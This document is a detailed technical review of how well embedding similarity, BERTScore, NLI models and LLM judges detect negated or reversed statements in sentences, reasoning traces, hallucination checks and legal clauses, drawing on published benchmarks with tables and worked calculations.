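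Deng tested whether a system based on cosine similarity could reject near-copies with a different meaning. The test used a store of 2,222 sentences and 300 queries, none of which had a correct match in the store, though each had a near-copy there with some words swapped. The system could decline to answer using a similarity cutoff that Deng had set on a separate sample of queries. It should have declined all 300, but it answered 99% of them, always with the near-copy. When the store contained both the correct match and a near-copy, cosine ranked the correct match first only 47% of the time. On a store of ordinary Quora questions, the same method ranked the correct match first 86% of the time and separated answerable from unanswerable queries with an AUROC of 0.985.

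## What happens when whole reasoning traces and answers are compared with references?

A reversal is harder to detect in a whole trace than in a single sentence, because one changed step has little effect on the similarity score when most steps are unchanged. When correct texts are worded differently from the reference and wrong texts stay on the subject, similarity scores separate the two poorly or not at all. Two published results report perfect or near-perfect detection, but the correct traces in one were exact copies of the reference, and the wrong answers in the other belonged to different questions.

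### Negated steps without a reference

The 2022 metric suite *ROSCOE* can compare a trace either with a reference solution or with the problem that the trace is meant to solve. Its step-level score averages the rescaled cosine of each step's closest match. For a trace with N steps, h₁ to h_N, and comparison sentences r₁, r₂ and so on, the formula is

score = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)] / 2

The separate NLI score is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction between any step and any sentence of the problem.

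To test these scores, Golovneva and colleagues took correct solutions from six datasets and used a program to alter half of them. In five of the datasets, the alterations included negating a step. They used Somers' D, which is twice the AUROC minus 1, to measure how well each score separated altered from unaltered solutions. The table shows their results for negated steps, converted to AUROCs. In this test, the scores compared each solution only with its problem.

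| Dataset | General encoder | NLI-trained encoder | Fine-tuned encoder | NLI contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQASC (common sense) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| EntailmentBank (science) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The general encoder did little better than guessing, and BERTScore stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. This is weak evidence about reversals, because a problem often doesn't say whether a given step is true, so there may be no original statement to compare a negated step with.

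The NLI-trained encoder did better on every dataset, as such encoders also did on single sentences. The fine-tuned encoder started from the same model, but Golovneva and colleagues trained it further, using a problem and its correct solution as a positive pair and the problem and an altered solution as a hard negative. The same rules produced the alterations for training and testing, so the encoder may simply have learned to recognise the program's edits. On EntailmentBank, its whole-trace score separated correct solutions from those with a negated step with an AUROC of 0.98, and from those with shuffled steps with an AUROC of 0.97. The shuffling result supports this suspicion, because shuffling leaves every claim intact.

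The NLI score worked well on EQASC and EntailmentBank but not on the other three datasets. In mathematics, most steps are calculations that the problem doesn't state, so their negations contradict nothing in it. ProofWriter's solutions do restate facts and rules from the problem, but using the highest probability may cause false alarms there. One example has 20 facts and rules and a 9-step solution, which makes 180 pairs of a step and a fact or rule. If the NLI model wrongly labelled 1% of pairs as contradictions, independently, 84% of correct solutions of this size would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰).

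Models also make errors of this kind when no program inserts them. Five experts annotated 200 GPT-3 solutions to school mathematics problems for Golovneva and colleagues. In 56 solutions, they found a step that covered largely the same things as the problem but contradicted it. In 57, they found steps that contradicted each other or were incoherent together. The most common fault was a missing step, in 81 solutions. The main results don't show how well any score detected the contradictions, because they give only the highest correlation across all kinds of error for each dataset.

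### When the correct trace is an exact copy

When given a reference solution to compare against, the general encoder separated solutions with a negated step from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 1.00 on all five datasets. Without a reference, it had scored 0.51 to 0.62.

An appendix explains why. Half of the solutions in the test were altered references, and the other half were the references themselves. An exact copy always gets the highest possible score, so any edit that lowers the score at all counts as detected. A program that only checked whether the two texts were identical would have done just as well. ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, also reached 1.00 for negated steps on all five datasets, and the whole-trace embedding score reached 1.00 for shuffled steps on EntailmentBank.

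The experiment therefore shows that the scores fall when the text changes, but not that they fall further for a reversal than for a paraphrase. Testing that would have required a third group of correct solutions in different words. Suppose a trace with one reversed step scores 0.99 and a correct trace in new wording scores 0.93. The reversal would count as detected in a test against exact copies, which score higher, but in actual use the metric would rank the reversed trace above the correct one.

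Even on this easy test, the fine-tuned encoder's whole-trace score reached an AUROC of only 0.87 for negated steps in MATH, so some negated solutions scored no lower than an exact copy. Golovneva and colleagues don't explain why.

The step-level average also misses some faults by design. Each step can match any reference step, so the order doesn't matter, and missing steps aren't counted. A trace that leaves out the correct conclusion can therefore still get full marks. On EntailmentBank, the AUROC was 0.48 for shuffled steps and 0.53 for deleted ones. A second *ROSCOE* score finds the best match in the trace for each reference step, then keeps the lowest of those similarities. With the same encoder, it detected deleted steps almost perfectly.

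### How one reversed step disappears in the average

Suppose a reference has 20 steps, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because they all concern the same problem. A model's trace copies 19 of the steps and reverses one. The reversed step has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its original and 0.6 with the rest.

The average of the step cosines is (19 + 0.92)/20 = 0.996, so the reversal costs 0.004. With *ROSCOE*'s rescaling, it costs only 0.002.

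A single vector for the whole trace hides the reversal even better. Assume this vector is the average of the 20 step vectors, each of length 1. The squared length of their sum is 20 + 20 × 19 × 0.6 = 248. Replacing one step with its reversal lowers the dot product of the two sums by only 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, so

cos(reference, trace) = (248 − 0.08)/248 ≈ 0.9997

More generally, for n steps with a cosine of ρ between them and one reversed step at cosine c, the result is

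1 − (1 − c) / (n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the steps had nothing in common (ρ = 0), the single vector would give a cosine of 0.996, the same as the step average. The shared subject makes up most of the length of both vectors, which pushes the cosine even closer to 1.

The table also includes a correct trace with all 20 steps reworded. Each reworded step has a cosine of 0.90 with its original and 0.6 with each of the other steps.

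| Method of comparison | One step reversed | All steps reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Average of step cosines | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| Cosine of the averaged vectors | 0.9997 | 0.992 |
| Lowest step cosine | 0.92 | 0.90 |

All three methods score the wrong trace higher. Using the lowest step cosine removes the dilution caused by averaging, but it can't help if the encoder places a reworded step farther from the reference than a reversed one. If the reworded steps scored 0.95 instead of 0.90, the lowest cosine would rank the two traces correctly, but both averages would still rank them incorrectly.

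Judging long traces by their lowest cosine can flag most of the correct ones, even with a cutoff that works for single sentences. If 5% of correctly reworded steps fall below the cutoff, independently of each other, 64% of correct traces with 20 steps will contain at least one such step and be flagged (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Real encoders don't simply average step vectors, so the exact figures will differ, but the drops in this example are too small to be useful. Golovneva and colleagues found that their embedding scores varied by about 0.01 unless they fixed the random seed, which is more than the reversal changed either average. The encoders in *ALEE* also became less accurate when the altered sentence was part of a paragraph.

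Dilution can also occur within a single long sentence, which may explain why the negated version outscored a harmless edit in the funding example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*. The paper calls this a well-known weakness of cosine when a negation sits inside a larger context, and uses it to explain the results of a larger test. In that test, a language model rewrote pairs of neighbouring sentences from US federal regulations, either keeping or changing their meaning. A cosine check then compared each rewritten pair with the closest pair in the regulations and gave no verdict on about half of the cases. Among the rest, it passed 1,185 of 4,751 pairs with a changed meaning and wrongly flagged only 6 of 10,606 faithful ones.

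However, negation may explain few of those misses. In one altered pair, the rewrite changes the tone more than it reverses the meaning, with a company that may charge a fee in "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances". The check's overall AUROC was 0.919, so cosine similarity worked fairly well on changes of this kind.

### Traces that reach right and wrong answers

In *TRACE-TS*, Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to identify a person's activity from wearable sensor data. The model lists observations, draws inferences from them, summarizes these and names an activity, such as opening a drawer. A larger model wrote the reference traces.

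BERTScore barely distinguished correct cases from incorrect ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, it averaged 95.61 when the model named the correct activity and 95.45 when it didn't. The largest gap in any of the seven datasets was 0.56 points, and in two datasets the incorrect cases scored higher. These averages don't show how often a wrong trace outscores a right one, which also depends on how widely the scores vary. But because the gap changes direction between datasets, a single cutoff is unlikely to work for all of them.

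LLM judges did much better at the same task. They marked the model's summary as agreeing with the reference summary in 88.7% of the correct cases and 14.8% of the wrong ones. Part of this difference comes from the design. The summary leads directly to the activity, so a trace that names the wrong activity will usually have a different summary too.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues made the comparison that *ROSCOE* lacked. They changed the reference traces in two ways and rescored the same model outputs against each version. One version paraphrased the steps, while the other kept the wording but cited the wrong sensors and linked steps to the wrong evidence. The table shows how many points each score lost. METEOR is an older metric based on matching words.

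| Change to the reference | BERTScore | METEOR | Inferences, LLM judge | Summary, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.56 | 4.63 | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| Wrong evidence | 0.49 | 6.08 | 24.35 | 72.01 |

BERTScore fell slightly more for the harmless change than for the harmful one, while the judges' scores changed almost only for the harmful one. Wrong evidence and reversed reasoning are different errors, but they pose the same difficulty for a metric because each changes only a few words.

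The judges' results don't quite fit the description of the edit. Their observation score gives no credit when two observations cite different sensors, so it should have fallen when the edit changed the sensors, but it rose by 1.18 points. Agreement on the summary fell sharply even though the edit was supposed to preserve the wording. The edit may have changed more than the paper describes, in which case BERTScore failed to detect an even larger change.

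Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, measured similarity to the correct answer after each step of Qwen2.5-32B's reasoning traces on competition mathematics problems. Guo averaged the token vectors of the problem and all the steps so far, then computed the cosine between that average and the averaged vectors of the correct answer. The similarity generally rose from step to step, but the curves for right and wrong solutions were hard to tell apart.

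Dilution alone could produce this result. The solutions averaged between 1,281 and 1,930 tokens, depending on the branch of mathematics. In a text of 1,500 tokens, a 5-token final answer contributes 0.3% of the average, so a wrong answer hardly changes it. Guo reports curves without error rates. The comparison is also an unusually hard case for cosine similarity because it sets a long derivation against a short number.

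Another measure did separate correct solutions from wrong ones. Guo used a second model to measure how uncertain the answer's next tokens were after each step. This uncertainty fell steadily in correct solutions but often stayed flat or rose in wrong ones, especially in the harder subjects. The measure still couldn't test for reversals, because a trace that argues clearly for the opposite conclusion could also reduce the uncertainty.

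### High similarity without agreement

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 11,515 questions from Reddit. The reference for each question was a language model's summary of the human replies. The average cosine similarity between answers and references ranged from 99.1% to 99.5% across the four models, while BLEU-1, a measure of shared words, ranged from 0.6% to 7.6%.

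Examples from Krishnappa and colleagues contradict their conclusion that the models preserve the meaning of the references while using almost entirely different words. Asked about the strangest unsolved mystery, one model answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference mentions the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a lost TV remote, but not Earhart, yet the cosine similarity was 99.52%. Another model answered a question about common words at work with a list of words such as "meeting" and "deadline". The reference describes the kinds of replies people gave, but the cosine similarity was still 97.95%.

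The likely cause is that the study averaged token vectors from RoBERTa-large, a general-purpose language model. Such vectors often give even unrelated texts high similarity scores. A simple control would have been to compare each answer with the reference for a different question. If those mismatched pairs averaged 98%, a score of 99.5% would be only three quarters of the way from unrelated to identical.

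The low BLEU-1 figures also exaggerate the contrast, because BLEU gives lower scores to answers shorter than the reference and the models were told to stay under 50 words. ROUGE-1, which measures shared words relative to the length of both texts, gave averages of 9% to 20%.

Krishnappa and colleagues also ran an NLI model on every pair. It labelled 3% to 9% of the answers as entailed by the reference, 4% to 7% as contradicting it and the rest as neutral. The study doesn't report the average cosine of the contradictory answers separately, but the overall average sets a lower limit on it. For Mistral-7B, the overall average was 0.9951, and 4.31% of the answers were contradictory. The contradictory answers' average would be lowest if every other answer had scored a perfect 1, and even then it would be 1 − 0.0049/0.0431, or about 0.89.

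The NLI labels are a poor guide to agreement here too. Many references describe the discussion instead of answering the question. For example, one reports that people had "varied preferences" about when to shower. An answer that recommends the morning neither follows from that statement nor contradicts it. The large neutral share may therefore reflect how the study built its references more than it reflects the models.

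### Checking answers against source documents

Research on hallucinations, meaning claims that a source document doesn't support, provides the clearest example of how the choice of wrong answers can determine a test's result. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) evaluates ways to detect hallucinations in systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. The main method combines three equally weighted scores: the cosine distance between answer and document, an NLI model's estimate of whether the document entails each sentence of the answer, and the share of words in the answer with no close match in the document. Higher values are meant to indicate a hallucination.

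Sinha chose the cutoff with conformal prediction, which uses known examples to set a cutoff that achieves a chosen detection rate. To catch 95% of hallucinations, the method scores several hundred known hallucinations and places the cutoff so that only the lowest 5% fall below it. The check then flags every answer at or above the cutoff. If new hallucinations resemble the known ones, it will catch about 95% of them, a share Sinha calls coverage. The method does not guarantee any particular false positive rate.

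| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Coverage | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

On swapped answers, the check flagged no faithful answers. Swapped answers differ from the document in both wording and content, so almost any metric can detect them. On HaluEval, where the wrong answers stay close to the document, the check flagged every faithful answer. A developer who tested only with swapped answers would not have seen this problem.

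The 50% figure for WikiBio needs caution because it rests on roughly 19 faithful texts, about 8% of the 238. For RAGTruth, the 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 95%. Flagging 94.5% of answers at random would give a false positive rate of 94.5%, so the score may have carried hardly any information there.

On HaluEval, the check did worse than random flagging. It passed only the answers with the lowest scores, and all of those were hallucinations. A higher cutoff didn't help. At a coverage of 80.6%, the check flagged 90.2% of the faithful answers, compared with 80.6% for random flagging. At these cutoffs, the check was more likely to flag a faithful answer than a hallucination. A difference in length or style between the two kinds of answer might explain this, but Sinha didn't test for one.

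Sinha ran several other methods on HaluEval to see whether they could do better. The last column of the table gives the balanced accuracy.

| Method | Coverage | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE encoder | 94.3% | 100% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% | 0.47 |
| BGE reranker | 94.9% | 99% | 0.48 |
| Two NLI models combined | 93.2% | 57% | 0.68 |
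| Combined score, higher cutoff | about 67% | about 78% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% | 0.80 |

The reranker reads both texts together and still failed, probably because rerankers usually score relevance, not agreement.

The judge's 7% false positive rate isn't directly comparable with the embeddings' 100%, because the judge missed a third of the hallucinations. Sinha therefore raised the combined score's cutoff until that score also caught about 67% of them. Its false positive rate was still about 78%, so the judge did better than the combined score even when both caught a similar share of hallucinations.

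The judge's advantage over the NLI models is less certain. If a developer matched the NLI models' coverage of 93.2% by also flagging a random 79% of the answers the judge had passed, the judge's false positive rate would rise from 7% to 81%, well above the NLI models' 57%. Conversely, dropping a random 28% of the NLI models' flags would lower their coverage to 67% and their false positive rate to 41%, still far above the judge's 7%. On these figures, the judge suits a system in which false alarms are a serious problem, while the NLI models may suit one in which misses are. A judge that gave a graded score instead of a single word might do better at high coverage.

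Sinha nevertheless groups the NLI models with the embeddings as methods that fail. The NLI models' false positive rate of 57% is too high for most uses, but it is far below the embeddings' 100% at nearly the same coverage. The study's abstract attributes the judge's result to GPT-4, although the experiment used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. An appendix also gives the judge's false positive rate as 11% instead of 7%. With only 200 test answers, the confidence interval for the 7% runs from 3.4% to 13.7%, which includes the 11%. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of how well current models would do as judges.

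None of these rates is specific to reversals. Sinha read 30 of the HaluEval hallucinations and described 87% as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that introduced a factual error, such as crediting a claim to the wrong source or stating it too broadly. Some of these may assert the opposite of the document, but Sinha didn't count how many. A check's error rate on reversals alone could be higher or lower than its rate on HaluEval as a whole.

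## Do models that read both texts together catch reversals?

Models that read both texts together can catch reversals that embeddings miss, but only if their training has taught them which differences matter. The NLI and paraphrase models of 2019 often treated sentences with the same words as having the same meaning. Training on harder pairs largely fixed this for the kinds of edit in the training data, but helped much less with other kinds. In a 2026 test on legal clauses, reversals changed an NLI model's scores far more than any embedding's, but the test included no paraphrases for comparison. The reliability of LLM judges depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the task.

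### What reading both texts makes possible

An encoder compresses each text before the two are compared. A cross-encoder computes each token's vector from the tokens of both texts. It does this with attention, which lets each token draw information from the others according to learned weights. Given "The valve is open" and "The valve is not open", the second "open" can draw on both the "not" beside it and the "open" in the first sentence, so the model can detect that the sentences contradict each other. Given "The leak caused the fire" and "The fire caused the leak", the model can match each noun with the same noun in the other sentence and check whether both are on the same side of the verb.

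An NLI model also avoids two limits of a single cosine score. It scores entailment, contradiction and neutrality separately, and it treats one text as the premise and the other as the hypothesis, so swapping the texts tests entailment in the other direction.

Reading both texts together is not enough by itself, as the failure of the reranker in Sinha's tests showed.

### Sentences with the same words

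*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tested whether models detect a change in word order. It addressed a gap in a popular collection of 400,000 pairs of Quora questions. Only about 1,000 of the pairs use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases. The collection therefore gives a model few examples from which to learn that word order can change the meaning.

To create harder pairs, Zhang and colleagues used a program that labelled each word or name in a sentence by type and rearranged those of the same type. A language model then selected the most fluent result. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" could become "Flights from Florida to New York". Most swaps changed the meaning, so the team also translated sentences into German and back to get paraphrases with nearly the same words. Five people judged each pair, and the full set has 108,463 pairs.

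The table shows accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs and on the Quora part of *PAWS*, before and after training on about 12,000 *PAWS* pairs. The first two models encode each sentence separately and classify a pair as a paraphrase if their cosine similarity is above 0.5. The other three compare words across the two sentences.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | *PAWS*, before | *PAWS*, after |
|---|---|---|---|
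| Bag of words, cosine | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM, cosine | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DecAtt, ignores word order | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of the pairs in this part are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would be right about 31% of the time. BERT did hardly better than that before the extra training. After the training, only DIIN and BERT beat the roughly 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

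The Wikipedia part of *PAWS* is larger, so separate encoders had more examples to learn from. Zhang and colleagues trained the models first on 656,000 automatically labelled pairs, then on the human-labelled ones. The BiLSTM with cosine reached 80.8%, so a model that encodes each sentence separately can learn a good deal about word order from enough examples. DecAtt compares the two sentences word by word, but it stayed at 55.8%, no better than always answering "not a paraphrase". It reached 88.8% when its word vectors came from a BiLSTM, which takes account of word order. Comparing words across sentences therefore helped only when the word vectors also carried information about position. Model size mattered less. DIIN, with 590,000 parameters, scored 91.8%, and BERT, with more than 100 million, scored 91.9%.

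Training on the Quora part of *PAWS* improved DIIN's score on the Wikipedia pairs about half as much as training on the Wikipedia part did. On a measure that combines precision and recall, DIIN scored 46.0 without any *PAWS* training, 70.5 after training on the Quora part and 92.9 after training on the Wikipedia part.

### Shortcuts in inference models

NLI models had similar problems. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested three shortcuts that a model might use to predict entailment. It might predict that a sentence entails any sentence made from its words, any unbroken string of its words, or any complete clause inside it. A model using the last shortcut would wrongly predict that "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" entails "The actor slept".

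The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. A shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, a large NLI dataset, were almost always right on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, so it always classified sentences like "The lawyer called the judge" as following from "The judge called the lawyer".

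The training data encouraged models to rely on word overlap. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that supported this shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut, treating such a negation as a sign of contradiction.

Adding 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates made the training data about 8% larger and brought most models to high scores on HANS. To test whether the models had learned more than the templates, McCoy and colleagues withheld some sentence types from the added examples. BERT did well on several of these types, but scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis. Those examples still included passives that did not entail it, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. The added examples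 also helped with comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which HANS doesn't contain, but mainly when the sentences were short.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people search for such weaknesses directly. Crowd workers saw a passage and a label and tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but fooled the current model. Other people checked the examples that fooled it, and the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data. They did this for three rounds. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on each round's test set and on SNLI, the older caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues.

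| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% |
| Plus all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |

Training on each round of data raised the model's score on that round's test set, but the model still did poorly on the next round's. Its SNLI score barely changed, so it didn't reveal these weaknesses. The test sets contain only examples that had fooled a model, so a score below the 33% expected from guessing doesn't mean that the model was usually wrong. In round 3, only 8.6% of the sentences people wrote led to a confirmed error.

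Nie and colleagues also ran an older set of stress tests. The data from the three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9% and on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Accuracy on negation hardly changed, from 61.9% to 62.2%. The negation test only appends a phrase such as "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged, so it measures whether an irrelevant "not" misleads the model. A check with this weakness could flag a correct answer because it contains a "not".

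### Too little negation to learn from

Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, objected that such tests reward a model for ignoring negation. They found negations in 1.2% of the sentences in SNLI, 7.2% in RTE and 22.6% in MNLI. Only MNLI's share falls within the range for ordinary English, which runs from 9% in Wikipedia to 30% in written conversations. Even in MNLI, the negation often doesn't affect the correct label. In samples of 100 pairs with a negation, removing it left the label unchanged in 52% of the MNLI pairs, 48% of the SNLI pairs and 76% of the RTE pairs. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) notes that later work found the same pattern in other language-understanding datasets.

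To create pairs in which negation matters, Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs from each dataset and negated the main verb of the first sentence, the second sentence or both. This gave 4,500 new pairs, which people had to label because negation doesn't simply flip the original label. For example, "Two people are working on computers" entails that they are near the computers, but if they are not working on them, they may or may not be near them.

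The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the original pairs and on a held-out 30% of the new ones, before and after it trained on the other 70%. The last column gives the percentage of all the new pairs that have the most common label.

| Dataset | Original pairs | Negated, before | Negated, after | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.8% | 64.4% | 88.2% | 78.9% |
| SNLI | 91.6% | 52.0% | 75.3% | 56.5% |
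| MNLI | 87.9% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 39.3% |

The gain on RTE is less impressive than it looks, because a model could get most of it by learning to answer "no entailment" every time. On MNLI, which has longer and more varied texts, training hardly helped. The small number of new pairs, about 1,050 among some 400,000, probably doesn't explain this, because they were an even smaller share of the SNLI data, where accuracy rose by 23 points. Hossain and colleagues suggest that such models may be unable to learn the finer points of negation in texts like MNLI's. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but they tested only three models, all from 2018 and 2019, so their results are weak evidence about what later models can learn.

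### Reversed legal clauses

*LexFlip*, the set of altered legal sentences from September 2026, tests reversals more directly. Baral took French sentences from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and road safety, and made one small edit to each that changed its legal force. The edits replaced "must" with "may" or the reverse, exchanged insurer and insured, removed a negation, multiplied an amount by ten, or changed "all" to "some" or "before" to "after". A smaller group changed connectives, such as "and" to "or". After a filter removed ungrammatical results, 373 pairs remained, with an average token Jaccard of 0.93 and none below 0.75.

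Baral designed *LexFlip* to supplement two weaker checks from *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), which required a metric of legal meaning to score identical sentences at 100% and unrelated ones at 0%. A metric that only counts shared words passes both. *LexFlip* adds an edited sentence between these extremes and measures the score's drop as a fraction of the gap between the scores for identical and unrelated sentences. The scores below are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each metric.

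| Metric | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Edited scored lower | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 93.3% | 0.670 |
| NLI, edited to original | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 77.2% | 0.473 |
| NLI, original to edited | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 77.7% | 0.424 |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 86.3% | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 99.2% | 0.079 |
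| LaBSE embedding | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 100% | 0.039 |
| mE5-base embedding | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.266 | 100% | 0.034 |
| BERTScore, CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 100% | 0.022 |

The edit changed the scores of all seven embedding and BERTScore metrics by between 0.022 and 0.039 of their range, less than it changed simple word overlap. It changed the NLI model's score by 0.670 of its range. Running the NLI model in both directions and keeping the lower entailment score clearly helped, as one would expect with edits like "must" to "may", which preserve entailment in one direction.

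In the table, the embeddings scored the edited sentence below an identical copy every time, while the NLI model did so for 93.3% of the items. This is weak evidence that the embeddings are better, because any drop in score counts as a success here, as in the *ROSCOE* tests that used exact copies. The NLI model's failures are more informative. In about 25 cases (6.7%), it rated the altered law at least as close to the original as the original was to itself.

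The 0.670 drop is also limited as evidence because it is measured against an identical text. A check on model outputs has to accept paraphrases, and *LexFlip* contains none, as Baral acknowledges. Even for exact copies, the NLI model's average entailment probability was only 0.78, and it reached 0.99 for just 1.3% of them. If faithful rewordings scored as low as reversals, the drop could not distinguish between them. This is a real possibility, since Frias's NLI model did little better than chance on separately written instructions. Baral also notes that the edits resemble typical NLI training examples, so the model may have recognised their form without tracking their legal effect.

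The results vary by type of edit. Baral reports them only as averages over 13 scorers, four of which read both texts together (three versions of the NLI score and the judge). Dropping a negation lowered scores by an average of 0.333 of the range. If the other nine scorers reacted as little as they did overall, those four must have averaged a drop of about 1, as they would for an unrelated clause. Swapping insurer and insured lowered scores by only 0.035 on average. Since the other nine can't have negative values, the four averaged at most 13 × 0.035 / 4, or about 0.11. They therefore almost missed a change in who owes what to whom, much as BERT missed swaps of subject and object in HANS. The exact values could easily shift because only 21 clauses had a negation dropped and 14 had the parties swapped, but the gap is wide.

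The judge, a DeepSeek chat model, rated each pair from 1 to 10 and averaged 6.69 for clauses whose legal force had changed. In 13.7% of cases it scored the altered clause as high as an exact copy. This is partly because its instructions followed a scale that Beauchemin and colleagues designed for law students, which takes off one point for each legal error, and a reversal can count as a single error. With a prompt that followed this scale closely, the edit lowered the judge's score by 0.421 of its range. With a bare instruction, the drop was 0.687, slightly more than the NLI model's. Baral's conclusion that only NLI reacts to the edit therefore holds only for some prompts.

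One inconsistency persisted across every change of prompt. The judge gave 4.72 when "may" replaced "must" but 8.02 when "must" replaced "may". It seemed to treat removing a duty as much more serious than adding one. That is defensible for rating harm, but it is a poor way to measure whether two clauses mean the same thing.

Ranking the metrics by their agreement with human ratings would not have shown which ones detect reversals. Baral compared the same metrics' scores with law students' ratings of 297 simplified insurance clauses. The difference in length between the two texts correlated with the ratings at 0.641, more strongly than the NLI model (0.395) or any embedding, probably because the students took off points for omissions, which make a text shorter. On *LexFlip*, the length measure's scores covered only 0.011 of its range.

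### Judges and negated statements

LLM judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject true statements because they contain a negation. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,950 statements from three hallucination datasets. GPT-4o inserted one "not" into each statement, reversing whether it was true. Three runs of GPT-4o then had to approve each edited statement, and the researchers checked the statements by hand.

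Four small models judged the statements before and after negation. The table covers 1,200 statements from HaluEval, half faithful and half hallucinated. The last two columns describe the negated versions.

| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, negated | Hallucinations flagged | Faithful statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.4% | 48.5% | 84% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 50.7% | 70% | 31% |
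| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 51.4% | 96% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.3% | 42.0% | 78% | 6% |

Mistral caught nearly all the faithful statements that became false when "not" was added, but it also rejected 93% of the statements that became true. It would have looked like an excellent judge on a test containing only reversals. No combination of worked examples and step-by-step reasoning raised any of the models above 53.5% on the negated statements.

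Some of these rejections may be reasonable. Suppose a document dates a pump failure to May, and a false answer says it happened in March. "The pump did not fail in March" is true, but a judge could fairly reject it because it doesn't say when the pump failed, and the document may never mention March. Seo and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so their results are a reason for caution about small judges. Sinha's GPT-4o-mini judge made the opposite errors on HaluEval, with few false alarms and many misses.

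### Related statements that don't support each other

A judge may also have to decide whether one step of a trace supports the next. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) tests a similar skill with 3,008 questions from school materials. Each question has an assertion and a reason, and the model must decide whether the reason explains the assertion. In one biology question, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement and the reason is that the medulla controls coughing. Both are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

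Liu and colleagues scored 21 open models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. When both statements were true, the smallest models mostly answered "no" and the largest answered "yes" too often. Llama-3.3-70B recognised 85% of the real explanations but rejected only 64% of the false ones. The best models, from three different families, all scored 0.55.

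A smaller test on GPT-5-mini gave the same figure. Out of 100 real explanations it accepted 88, and out of 100 unrelated or merely related reasons it rejected 66:

MCC = (88 × 66 − 34 × 12) / √(100 × 100 × 122 × 78) ≈ 0.55

So it accepted about a third of the reasons that explained nothing. A judge with this weakness could approve a trace whose steps are all true but don't lead to its conclusion.

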